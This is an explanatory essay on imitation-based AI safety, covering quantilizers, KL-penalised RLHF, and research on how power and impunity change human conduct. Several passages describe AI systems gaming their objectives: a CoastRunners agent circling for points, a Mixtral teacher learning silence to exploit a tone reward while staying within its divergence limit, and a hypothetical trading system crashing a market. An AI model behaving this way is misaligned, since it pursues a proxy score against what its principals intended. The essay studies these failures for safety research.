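# How humans behave when given broad system access and unchecked power

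## Why an AI safety proposal depends on how a powerful human would behave

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, including harm their designers never intended. Some proposals have a system copy what a human would do in its place, or at least stay close to it. These proposals assume that a human in the system's position would rarely do anything terrible. But an advanced AI system may be able to read and change more records than any clerk, act faster than a supervisor can follow, and run in thousands of copies at once. Nobody has observed a person with that kind of power and no one checking them, so researchers have to infer how often such a person would do serious harm from psychology, workplace records and history.

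### Why copy a human at all

A designer usually tells a system what to do by giving it a score to maximise, and the score leaves things out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives some well-known examples. A program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures meant to evolve a fast walk grew large legs and fell over. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more serious case, so far hypothetical, in which a system tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

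A human trader given the same instruction would know without being told that the client didn't want the market crashed. Imitation learning is meant to capture that unspoken knowledge by training a system to act as a person would. The demonstrator is the person, real or imagined, whose behaviour the system copies or stays close to.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the boldest case for the method. Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. The argument seems right about extinction but is weaker about control, because no human has ever had the means to take over the world, so the historical record cannot show who would have done it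 given the chance. The argument also does not cover harms well short of extinction.

Pure imitation also has a practical drawback. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observes that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and people want AI systems that do better than that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the same drawback but credits imitation with a safety benefit, because the system would only be trying to produce outputs from "safe humans". This argument assumes that the humans being imitated are safe.

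### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop as a compromise between imitating a demonstrator and maximising usefulness. It starts from the base distribution, which gives the probability that the demonstrator would take each possible action. Someone who wants to raise money for a charity might have a 30 percent probability of writing to past donors, a 10 percent probability of holding a dinner, and a probability very close to zero of forging a cheque. A quantilizer ranks all the actions by estimated usefulness, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

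When q is 1, a quantilizer simply imitates the human demonstrator. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that can choose only among actions the demonstrator might have taken. In between, it should be more useful than the demonstrator, because it discards their mediocre actions, and less strange than a maximiser, because it takes only actions a human had some chance of taking.

Taylor's main result puts a limit on what the extra usefulness can cost. Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), zero or more, which the estimate of usefulness misses. Write D(a) for the demonstrator's probability of taking the action and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. Actions below the cut-off have Q(a) = 0. Actions above it started with probabilities that add up to q, and these must grow by a factor of 1/q to add up to 1, so Q(a) = D(a)/q. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets somewhat less.) No action's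 probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, and the bound follows in two lines:

Quantilizer's expected cost = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a)

= (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a) = (1/q) × demonstrator's expected cost.

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent of actions does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the demonstrator, and one that picks from the top 1 percent does at most 100 times as much.

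The two sides are equal when all the harmful actions are in the top fraction. This is quite likely for some harms. For example, fraud is an effective way to raise money if the damage is ignored, so it would be near the top of a ranking by money raised.

Carey also sets out a proof that no other method has a better guarantee if only the average hidden cost under the base distribution is known. In the worst case for any rule for choosing actions, the whole hidden cost comes from the action whose probability the rule raises by the largest factor. A rule that raises some action's probability 100-fold could therefore incur 100 times that average. A rule that sometimes picks actions the demonstrator would never take has no limit on its losses.

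The guarantee depends on hidden costs never being negative. Suppose 99 percent of a demonstrator's actions each bring a hidden benefit of 1 and the remaining 1 percent each bring a hidden loss of 99. The average is zero, so the demonstrator looks harmless. But if that 1 percent ranks highest on estimated usefulness, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 picks only those actions and loses 99 every time. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. Counting harmful acts avoids this problem because a count cannot fall below zero, but it ignores any hidden good the demonstrator was doing.

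### What the bound does with the human rate

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the plans a human might produce is seriously harmful, and q is 1/100. Of a million plans drawn from the base distribution, ten would be harmful, and the quantilizer would keep the 10,000 most useful. In the worst case, those 10,000 include all ten harmful plans, so the chance of picking a harmful one is at most 1 in 1,000.

Suppose the human's true rate of harmful plans is 50 times higher than estimated. The million plans then contain 500 harmful ones, and all 500 may be among the 10,000. The bound rises to 1 in 20, even though the quantilizer is the same and the proof is still valid.

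| Share of human plans that are harmful | Bound with q = 1/10 | Bound with q = 1/100 | Bound with q = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 2,000 (50 times higher) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |

A designer who knew about the higher rate could restore the 1-in-1,000 limit, but only by raising q to 1/2. The system would then choose at random from the better half of what a person might do, which is hardly an improvement on the person. A wrong assumption about human behavior therefore makes the method either less safe or much less useful.

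These figures are for one choice. If the system makes a thousand separate choices, each with a bound of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of harmful plans is at most one. The bound weakens further when a single harm takes several steps and the system quantilizes each step separately, because the factors of 1/q multiply. At q = 1/100, a sequence of three steps can become a million times more likely than it was for the human. MIRI reports Taylor's own finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and notes that the method depends strongly on how the designer specifies the action distribution.

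### Where the trusted distribution comes from

The derivation takes the demonstrator's expected cost as given and multiplies it by 1/q. Carey makes this explicit by defining a demonstration as adequate if its average hidden loss is at most some number k, and then proving results for any k. The reasoning is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions as long as the teacher's conduct shows them. But if the teacher cheats once in 2,000 plans, the demonstration includes the cheating too.

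*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares using a quantilizer to picking an apple at random from a large heap. If only one apple is rotten, the pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked that particular apple. The survey then asks where "trusted" distributions come from and how anyone would estimate the expected error, which in the analogy means finding out how many apples are rotten. It also warns that raising the acceptable level of risk seems to improve performance, while the danger grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

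Measuring how often a demonstrator causes rare harms takes an enormous number of observations. Carey tested quantilizers on three simple video-game tasks with human demonstrations. The largest set, for a one-legged hopping robot, held 3,835 attempts by Carey and one student volunteer. If an observer watched a person make that many attempts at a more consequential task and noticed no serious harm, the observer could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only harm rates above roughly 1 in 1,300. At q = 1/100, the bound on the quantilizer's harm rate would then be about 1 in 13. Ruling out a demonstrator harm rate of 1 in 100,000 would take some 300,000 observations without harm, all under the conditions the AI system will face.

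The experiments showed that quantilizing can help. In all three games, the maximiser scored high on the stated goal but did badly on the real one, where the quantilizers beat it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Nobody playing these games held power over anyone, so the results are not evidence of how often a powerful demonstrator does harm.

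### Penalties for straying from human behaviour

Developers of language models use a looser method related to the quantilizer. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to maximise a reward minus a penalty that grows as its behaviour departs from the original model's. This departure is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability under the new model to its probability under the original, averaged over the actions the new model takes. The new model therefore receives a large penalty if it often takes an action that the original almost never took. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still describes the KL penalty as the most common way to keep a learned reward accurate during training, though one that limits how much the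 model can learn.

The demonstrator's conduct matters here too, even if the copy is perfect, because the more likely the human is to do a harm, the less divergence it takes to make that harm certain. Turning an outcome of probability p into a certainty takes a divergence of log(1/p), measured in nats. That is about 11.5 nats for a harm that the human would do once in 100,000 times, and about 7.6 nats for one that the human would do once in 2,000.

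A model of a trusted human is also never a perfect copy. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the penalty measures distance from such a model instead of from the human. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot reliably predict what the person would do, so it has to give some probability to actions the person would never take. A reward-seeking system can then take those actions and incur only a small penalty.

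The proof pairs every hypothesis the imitator has about the human demonstrator with a second one, which makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before and then predicts whatever behavior earns the most reward. The data so far fit both equally well, so they cannot rule out the second. The imitator can only assign it a lower probability for being more complicated, and the reduction is small if the event and the goal are simple to describe. A near-optimal policy can therefore stay close to the imitator no matter how safe the demonstrator is. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep happening.

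Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The model played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. A fixed limit held its total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Under the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then sent an empty reply, which the scoring model rated as neutral and therefore better than the risk of a gloomy one. Most of the divergence came at the start of the conversation, and staying silent afterwards added very little. When another language model, GPT-3.5, compared transcripts, it preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat teacher 88.7 percent of the time. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly meets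 remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The trained model stayed within the limit on divergence from the original Mixtral, which imitates humans, but diverged from any human by more than that limit.

A sulking chatbot is a mild failure, and the theorem is about an idealised predictor that no computer can run. Reward is often easier to extrapolate to new situations than a person's behaviour, although a system that cannot tell what a person would do in a new situation may not know what earns reward there either. In a chess position nobody has seen before, for example, winning still means the same thing, but a player's past games don't determine their next move.

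Later papers have mostly tried other methods without refuting the theorem. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) finds that the KL penalty clearly helps with an ordinary learned reward but is unnecessary with one trained to underrate unfamiliar answers. *Gradient Regularization* steers training towards regions where the reward is more reliable. Both approaches rely more on the reward and less on the human anchor. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports problems with a related penalty that compares the situations two policies lead to. Its experiments in four small grid worlds searched for a penalty weight that would rank a good policy above both a safe but timid one and one that exploits a faulty reward. For one type of policy, such a weight existed in every run of one world and in no run of the other three. For another type,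 it existed in some runs of two of those three worlds, but never in more than 60 percent of them.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues favour an imitator that asks for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible hypothesis about the human. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the human for help with the remaining probability. Its requests become rare over time. With high probability, a system that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the real human. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator at a practical scale. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for settings where some mistakes are permanent. Their agent also needs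 its mentor less over time, and it still learns to earn high reward.

Asking a demonstrator for help makes an imitator more accurate, but it doesn't change how the demonstrator behaves. Cohen and colleagues promise safety from a given act only if the demonstrators never attempt it, and their example of a trusted policy is "randomly sampled humans". Almost any human sampled would also be unfamiliar with having broad power and no supervision. An imitator trained on ordinary people would have to guess how they would act in that situation, and a demonstrator it consulted would also be finding out.

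### What changes when a human takes the system's place

A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recalls the researcher Stuart Armstrong suggesting that an AI is aligned with humans only "in certain circumstances, at certain levels of power". Humans may be aligned with one another only within similar limits. Moving a person from an ordinary job into an AI system's position changes at least three things, and evidence about one of them may not apply to the others.

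Reach is how much a person or system can read, change or destroy from its position. With more reach, the same lapse does more damage and new harms become possible, even if the person's character hasn't changed. A payroll clerk who gives in to curiosity might look up a neighbour's salary, but with access to the whole country's medical records, the same clerk could look up anyone's medical history. Much of this reach comes from privileged access, which is permission to see or change records or systems closed to most people. An insider is someone who does harm through access they were legitimately given.

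A check is anything that makes misuse likely to be noticed, stopped or punished, such as an access log that somebody reads, a second signature, a newspaper or a court. Checks can be strong even where reach is wide, as when a bank employee can move millions but only with a colleague's approval. An unattended roadside stall with a cash box has almost no checks, though the reach it gives is tiny. A low rate of theft at the bank may be due more to the approval requirement than to the honesty of the staff.

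The sense of power is the feeling that one can control other people or outcomes without depending on them. It often accompanies broad access and weak checks, but not always. A night-shift database administrator may be able to delete a company's records and still feel unimportant. If a sense of power changes how people act, a person who knew they held an AI system's position might behave differently than they did in their previous job.

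This makes it important to say which human the system copies. A designer might record people at ordinary work and give the copy far more power than they ever had. Those people never felt powerful while they were recorded, but they formed their habits under supervision, and the copy will meet situations they never did. Alternatively, the system might predict what a person would do if they held its position. All three changes would then affect the prediction, and a more accurate prediction would reproduce any corruption that comes with them.

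### Measuring harm

The harm rate is the expected number of harmful acts of a stated severity per stated unit, such as a task or a user-year (one person holding access for one year). The severity matters because a rate that counts idle snooping doesn't estimate the rate of sabotage, and the unit matters because people and machines work at very different speeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers in some job commit one serious abuse per 1,000 user-years, a rate their employer would hardly notice, and that each completes 2,000 tasks a year. That is 1 abuse in 2 million tasks. With q = 1/100, the bound is 1 in 20,000, so a system that completes a million tasks a day could commit up to 50 serious abuses a day in expectation.

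Real figures nearly always start from an ordinary-human baseline, which is the harm rate among people with normal jobs, access and checks. They also depend on the detection rate, the share of harmful acts that are recorded. If one abuse in ten is recorded, the true rate is ten times the recorded one, and the missing nine are probably not a random sample, since people with more access to the records tend to find it easier to hide what they did. Selection, the tendency of certain kinds of people to seek, win or be screened out of powerful positions, can raise or lower the rate. Background checks may remove some dishonest people, while the attractions of power may draw in others. The 50-fold error in the worked example is invented, and whether ordinary-human data could be that far off is an empirical question.

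## Theories of how power changes conduct

Writers have explained the bad reputation of powerful people in at least four ways. Power may change the people who hold it. It may free them to act on traits and goals they already had. Impunity may be the real cause, in which case feeling powerful hardly matters. Or power may attract and reward worse people, so that high office looks corrupting when it isn't. Writers often mix these explanations, but the explanations lead to very different predictions about how a demonstrator will behave when a designer picks them at random and puts them in an AI system's position.

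### Power changes the person

The historian Lord Acton gave this view its best-known wording in April 1887: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." The line is from a letter to Mandell Creighton, whose history of the papacy Acton had just reviewed. Creighton wanted historians to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. In the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Acton replies that any presumption should be against holders of power, and should grow stronger as their power grows.

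The sentences around that line suggest other explanations. Acton writes that the judgement of history has to make up for the lack of legal responsibility, which points to impunity. He also writes that great men are almost always bad, even when they have influence and no authority, which sounds more like a claim about who becomes great. The letter's examples fit any of these readings. They include Elizabeth I's reported request that a gaoler murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and William III's order to wipe out a Scottish clan. The examples are all crimes, and Acton does not count the rulers who committed none.

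If authority itself corrupts, anyone in Elizabeth's place might have done the same. A designer who chose a kind and honest demonstrator would gain little protection, because that person might not stay kind and honest after gaining authority.

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed a mechanism in 2003, the approach-inhibition theory of power. Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, calls it the dominant paradigm of the following decade. In this theory, an approach system moves people towards things they want, while an inhibition system works like an alarm, interrupting what they are doing, making them watchful and producing unpleasant feelings. The approach system dominates in powerful people because they have more rewards within reach and fewer people who can obstruct or punish them. People without power face more threats and constraints, so their inhibition system dominates.

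Power should therefore make people more attentive to possible rewards and more likely to see others as a means to their own ends. It should also make their thinking quicker and more automatic, and increase their positive emotion. They should act with less restraint, which makes socially inappropriate behaviour more likely.

Suppose a hospital clerk gets permission to open any patient's file. According to the theory, the clerk would be quicker to notice what they could learn from the files, such as a celebrity's diagnosis, and slower to think about the patient or the disciplinary code. The clerk would also feel good about the new access and be more likely to open the celebrity's file.

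Sabey and colleagues (2025), in *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, found the theory well supported in a meta-analysis. But "disinhibited" behaviour is a much wider category than harmful behaviour, and includes acts such as speaking first in a meeting. The theory could therefore be right about the direction of the change and still be of little use in predicting how often a powerful person would do something terrible. Keltner and colleagues also listed accountability among the conditions that might alter power's effects, so a theory about power in general may not describe unchecked power very well.

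An evolutionary version of the account tries to explain why people respond to power this way. An ancestor who used high status to get more food and more mates would have left more descendants. But nobody would have supported a challenger who announced that plan, and people are not very good liars, so the most successful challengers would have sincerely believed that the current leaders were corrupt and that they themselves would rule for everyone's benefit. Once in charge, they would have enjoyed power, felt that they deserved its rewards, and come to resemble the leaders they had overthrown.

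If this is right, a designer can't learn much by asking possible demonstrators how they would use power, because those who would abuse it could sincerely promise not to. The theory is speculative, though. Hunter-gatherer bands seem to have been fairly egalitarian, and their members worked to keep anyone from rising far above the rest, so it is unclear how often any member had the chance to behave like a chief. Even if the temptation is inherited, people can resist it, as George Washington reportedly did when he refused a crown.

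### Power frees what is already there

Sturm and Antonakis (2013), in *Interpersonal Power*, accept that power can profoundly change its holder, but add that it frees people to express themselves and that the results are not always predictably bad. A junior employee who dislikes a plan may keep quiet, while the head of the company can cancel it. The same freedom would let generous people act more generously and cruel people more cruelly.

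Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) tested a version of this idea in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*. They compared people with a communal orientation, who respond to what others need, with people who have an exchange orientation and expect a fair return for what they give. They predicted that communal people would associate power with responsibility and exchange-oriented people would associate it with self-interest. One study used words to bring power to mind unobtrusively, and two others used cues that occur naturally in a person's surroundings. According to Guinote's summary, power made the communal people more prosocial and the exchange-oriented people more self-interested. The finding supports the idea but doesn't show how far it extends, because seeing a cue that brings power to mind is very different from controlling a country's medical records.

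Tyler Sabey, who led the 2025 meta-analysis, takes a similar view. In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder*, Sabey compares power to caffeine because it "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". The approach-inhibition theory is partly compatible with this view, since it also proposes that power makes a person's social behaviour more consistent. The two accounts disagree mostly about the typical person, who becomes more dangerous if power changes people but may stay harmless if it only frees them to act as they already wanted to.

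On the trait-release account, it matters a great deal whom a quantilizer copies. Suppose that 99 people in 100 would never produce a seriously harmful plan, however much power they had, and that the hundredth would produce one in every 100 plans. Across the group, 1 plan in 10,000 would be seriously harmful, so a quantilizer with q = 1/100 that copies the whole group has at most a 1 in 100 chance of producing such a plan. If it instead copies one person chosen at random, there is a 99 in 100 chance that it will do no serious harm and a 1 in 100 chance that it has copied the hundredth person, in which case the bound is 1 and gives no protection. Screening demonstrators would therefore be extremely valuable, provided that someone could recognise the hundredth person before that person had power.

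Guinote argues that power strengthens whichever part of the self is active at the time, which could be a lasting value, the duties of a role or a goal that the situation has just suggested. If so, power may not bring out a stable trait, and powerful people would vary more from one situation to the next. Guinote also disagrees with Keltner and colleagues, arguing that powerful people mainly pursue goals, most of which have little to do with pleasure. In a survey of business managers in 15 countries, for example, growth of the business consistently came first.

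Guinote reports that power helps people pursue their priorities, but often at the risk of neglecting secondary goals, especially other people's needs and points of view. This weakens the case for copying humans because of the considerations they act on without stating. A trader who knew not to crash the market might pay less attention to those considerations after gaining enough power. Guinote's review also finds that reminders of social obligations can weaken or reverse the neglect. People also tend to use power more harshly when they feel it is under threat, which leaves open whether someone with completely secure power would behave better.

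### Impunity does the work

In Plato's *The Republic*, the character Glaucon describes justice as a compromise. People think that doing wrong benefits them and suffering wrong harms them, and that the harm outweighs the benefit. After experiencing both and finding that they can't do wrong without also suffering it, they agree to laws that forbid wrongdoing. Anyone who could do wrong safely would have no reason to keep to the agreement.

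Glaucon illustrates this with the story of a shepherd who, as Plato tells it, finds a ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting inwards and visible again when he turns it outwards. After testing this several times, he gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon asks the listener to imagine a second ring, with a just man wearing one and an unjust man the other, and says that both would end up behaving the same way.

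The story is a thought experiment, not evidence. In another translation of Plato, Glaucon says only that people would "commonly" suppose that nobody could resist, and Socrates spends much of the rest of the dialogue arguing that justice is worth having for its own sake. The ring removes the risk of punishment, but it also gives its wearer access to rooms that were closed to him and would probably make him feel powerful. Glaucon's example can't show which of these changes led to the murder.

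Economists have made the argument more exact. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treats law enforcement as a choice about the chance of catching and convicting offenders and about the size and form of the punishment. The essay *Crime and Punishment* starts from the premise that nobody can take obedience to the law for granted. In a common version of the model, a person with wealth W considers a crime that would bring a gain g. With probability p the authorities catch the offender, who loses the gain and pays a fine f. If U is the value the person places on a given amount of wealth, the person commits the crime when

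p × U(W − f) + (1 − p) × U(W + g) > U(W).

Someone who cares only about how much money they make on average will commit a crime when (1 − p) × g > p × f, where p is the chance of being caught, g is the gain and f is the fine. Suppose the gain is $1,000. If the chance of being caught is 1 in 10, a fine above $9,000 is enough to deter the crime. The fine has to exceed $99,000 if the chance is 1 in 100 and $999,000 if it is 1 in 1,000, and no fine is enough if the chance is zero.

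In the inequality, broader access raises g because there is more to take, and weaker checks lower p. These changes can make abuse worthwhile to a person whose character and mood have stayed the same. Someone who has never stolen from a well-audited employer may never have had a chance to steal that was worth the risk.

Conscience can be added to the model as m, the amount of money that would just make up for the guilt of committing the crime. The condition becomes (1 − p) × g > p × f + m, or g > m if there is no chance of being caught. Glaucon claims that g exceeds m for everyone once the prize is a kingdom. A less cynical economist could believe that m is very high for most people, particularly for murder. On the impunity account, a random demonstrator is dangerous to the extent that ordinary honesty depends on p and f. Data from workplaces with good checks can't show how much it depends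 on them.

Impunity may also change conduct without people weighing the consequences. The Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful, Intoxicated, Anonymous* describes anonymity as a separate cause of disinhibition, because people who hide their identity worry less about what others think. In an anonymous chatroom, this might lead to more honesty or more abuse. Anonymous people may feel no more powerful than before, so the effect supports the view that checks matter. But it also resembles trait release, since the outcome could depend on what the person was holding back.

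### Power attracts and rewards worse people

Some economists justify modelling politicians as self-interested by saying that politicians are just like everyone else. Econlib (2015) disagrees, at least about the average politician, and quotes a passage saying that people in power are about as likely to dislike using it as a very tender-hearted person is to become the whipping-master on a slave plantation. Gentle people would avoid that job, and an owner would have no reason to hire them. The passage adds that people in power would have to use it whether they wanted to or not, so the job's requirements matter as well as the applicants' character.

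The *Republic* also contains the idea that decent people avoid power. Socrates argues that a true ruler works for the benefit of the ruled, so any sensible person would rather receive that benefit than go to the trouble of providing it. If so, many of the people who compete for power want it for reasons other than benefiting the ruled.

Selection can produce a terrible historical record even if power changes no one's behavior. If 1 person in 100 would abuse unchecked power, and such people are 20 times as likely as others to reach high office, about 1 officeholder in 6 would be an abuser. A historian who attributed this rate to the effect of holding office would overestimate the chance that a randomly chosen person would abuse power by a factor of about 17.

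A commenter on Econlib suggests that people may also notice corruption more when the powerful are responsible for it. Historians rarely record the dishonesty of people without power.

This account is the most reassuring one for a designer who picks demonstrators at random, but random choice is harder than it sounds. If people knew that a powerful AI system would act as the demonstrator acts, the job of demonstrator would become a position of power and attract the people whom random choice was meant to avoid. Selection also doesn't always favour the worst people. Guinote reports that dominance, a drive to gain power over others, is the trait that best predicts a rise to power, and a dominant person may still be honest.

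### Where the accounts part

Someone with a high position usually feels powerful, faces weak checks and has competed for the job, so all four explanations can fit the same tyrant. Their predictions differ when only some of these conditions hold. The table compares a randomly chosen person in each situation with the same person in an ordinary job.

| Account | Feels powerful, but under strong checks | Unchecked, but doesn't feel powerful | Feels powerful and unchecked |
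|---|---|---|---|
| Power changes the person | More harm | Little change | More harm |
| Power frees existing traits and goals | Depends on the person | Little change | Depends on the person |
| Impunity does the work | Little change | More harm | More harm |
| Power attracts worse people | Little change | Little change | Little change |

"Little change" refers to how often the person would choose to do harm, not to how much damage each choice would do.

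Several of these accounts could be true at once. If feeling powerful tripled how often a person harmed others and impunity raised it tenfold, the two together might raise it 30-fold, and selection would make the record of actual rulers look even worse. Selection is less of a problem with minor officials, because few of them fought hard for their positions, though they did apply for them. Experimenters can avoid the problem by assigning power by coin toss, so that any difference between the groups can't be due to who wanted power.

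## Laboratory experiments that give people power

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis put 28 business students in charge of workers in a simulated company. Half of the students could raise pay, cut it or transfer a worker, while the other half could only persuade. MacLellan (2013) reports in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* that the managers with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion alone in only 32 of them. They also gave their workers lower ratings than the other managers did, and the more often they tried to influence a worker, the less they valued that worker. Only 35 percent of the managers with powers were willing to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79 percent of those without, a difference of six people between groups of 14.

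These results are better evidence of contempt than of harm, because giving someone a raise is not an abuse of power. MacLellan tried to repeat the experiment with seven students, who supervised imaginary Sudoku solvers by email. MacLellan counted only two uses of power in 28 attempts, but the count included only threats, and every student who could offer a raise did so. Three of the seven openly doubted that the workers existed.

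Power doesn't always make people dismissive. In *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, Overbeck and Park (2001) had students play powerful or powerless roles in an email exchange. Those in the powerful role were better at telling apart the people they dealt with, but lost some of this advantage when a task focused their responsibility on the organisation. How people treat subordinates may therefore depend partly on what they think their job is.

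### Leaders who set their own pay

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, let leaders take real money from other people. They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly chose 162 of them as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to split money with followers in the same room, and the followers had no say.

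The default option paid the leader slightly more than each follower, and a prosocial option paid everyone the same. An antisocial option gave the leader an extra $2.80 but cost the followers $3.36 in total, so the group lost money overall. Some leaders also had a very antisocial option, which gave them $8.40 and cost the followers $10.08. Bendahan and colleagues counted leaders with three followers instead of one, or four options instead of three, as more powerful.

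| Leader's position | Most the leader could gain | What that cost each follower | Estimated share choosing an antisocial option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | $2.80 | $3.36 | 39% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | $2.80 | $1.12 | 61% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | $8.40 | $10.08 | 59% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | $8.40 | $3.36 | 78% |

The most powerful leaders were twice as likely as the least powerful to take money from their followers. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to power itself. Three followers shared the same total loss, so leaders may have felt better about taking the money because each follower lost only $1.12. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to raiding public funds, where each taxpayer loses very little. The fourth option also tripled what a leader could gain, and someone who would turn down $2.80 might take $8.40.

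The economic model of crime helps to separate these effects. In this model, a person who faces no punishment does wrong if the gain, g, outweighs the guilt, m. Bendahan and colleagues use a similar model and assume that power lowers m. Their leaders faced no punishment. Adding followers left g unchanged, so in this model the increase from 39 to 61 percent must come from a lower m, either because the leaders had more power or because each follower lost less. Adding an option raised g, which could explain the increase to 59 percent even if power did not affect m.

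Bendahan and colleagues described similar positions to 90 other students and had them rate the leader's power, because asking the leaders themselves whether they felt powerful might have influenced their behaviour. The average rating was about 4.7 out of 7 for the weakest position and 5.8 for the strongest, so the experiment compared people who had some power with people who had more.

Their other experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had just endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, 270 students said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3.3 percent chose the antisocial option. The researchers told everyone the result. The 168 leaders in the final sample then made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. All started with one follower and three options, and 96 kept the same conditions throughout. The other 72, chosen at random, received two more followers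 in the second stage and a very antisocial option in the third.

Most of the leaders had rejected the antisocial option in the poll. Of those who then gained power, 81 percent chose an antisocial option at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 percent of those who didn't. About half of those who gained power chose one at least half the time, compared with a fifth of the others.

In the group that gained power, the estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was 20 percent at the start, 25 percent with more followers and 39 percent with the new option. Most of the increase therefore came when leaders could take more. In the other group, the chance stayed between 13 and 15 percent, so making fifteen unpunished decisions didn't by itself make people greedier.

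In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment in which 177 leaders each made a single decision. Having more options again led to more selfish payouts. Having more followers led to them only indirectly, by making leaders reason in a less principled way about moral dilemmas, and the researchers call this evidence "suggestive". The number of options a leader has seems to affect payouts more reliably than the number of followers.

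Bendahan and colleagues also measured the leaders' honesty with a personality questionnaire seven weeks beforehand. More honest leaders made fewer antisocial choices at the start (a standardised coefficient of −0.33). But the researchers found no sign that honesty reduced the effect of gaining power, although with only 168 leaders they could have missed a moderate protective effect. An honesty test might therefore help a designer choose demonstrators who start with a lower harm rate, but it might not stop that rate from rising once they have power.

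Gaining power increased antisocial choices more than twice as much among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low levels. Vanessa Bohns of Cornell University, quoted in Hot Air's *Does testosterone make people greedy?* (2014), cautioned against interpreting this too broadly. She argued that power and testosterone make people less inhibited, which is different from making them corrupt. Nicole Mead and colleagues found in 2018 that power increased a harmful form of narcissism among people with high testosterone, but Mead told PsyPost that about 85 percent of the sample did not become narcissistic when given power.

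### Averages across many studies

*The approach-inhibition theory of power*, an October 2025 meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey, combines 1,712 effect sizes from 813 independent samples with 269,534 participants. It finds that power influences behaviour mainly through emotion. Its category of disinhibited behaviour is too broad to show how often powerful people cause harm. According to a summary by the W. P. Carey School of Business, powerful people more often help others and speak up, but they also more often act aggressively and sexually harass others.

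Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, separate harmless behaviour, such as innovation and sharing knowledge, from harmful behaviour, such as dishonesty, aggression, corruption and abusive leadership. After correction for measurement error, power correlated at 0.21 with harmless behaviour and 0.19 with harmful behaviour. The correlation with harmful behaviour was 0.11 before correction and is based on 80 effect sizes and 17,990 people.

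A correlation of 0.19 is small. If power and harmful behaviour both followed a bell curve, 56 percent of the more powerful half of people would be in the worse-behaved half, compared with 44 percent of the less powerful half. The results also vary widely between studies. Wei and Jiao estimate that 80 percent of the true correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.51, so in some settings people with more power probably behave better. The harmful category is also broad and includes competitive behaviour and companies investing too much.

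Wei and Jiao also compare feeling powerful with holding a powerful position. For harmless and harmful behaviour together, the correlation was 0.23 with felt power and only 0.09 with position. The comparison is imperfect because Wei and Jiao counted role-playing experiments as studies of felt power, although such experiments can also give people a position. Surveys may also exaggerate the link between felt power and behaviour when the same person reports both. It is therefore uncertain whether an administrator with enormous access would behave much as before as long as the access didn't make them feel important.

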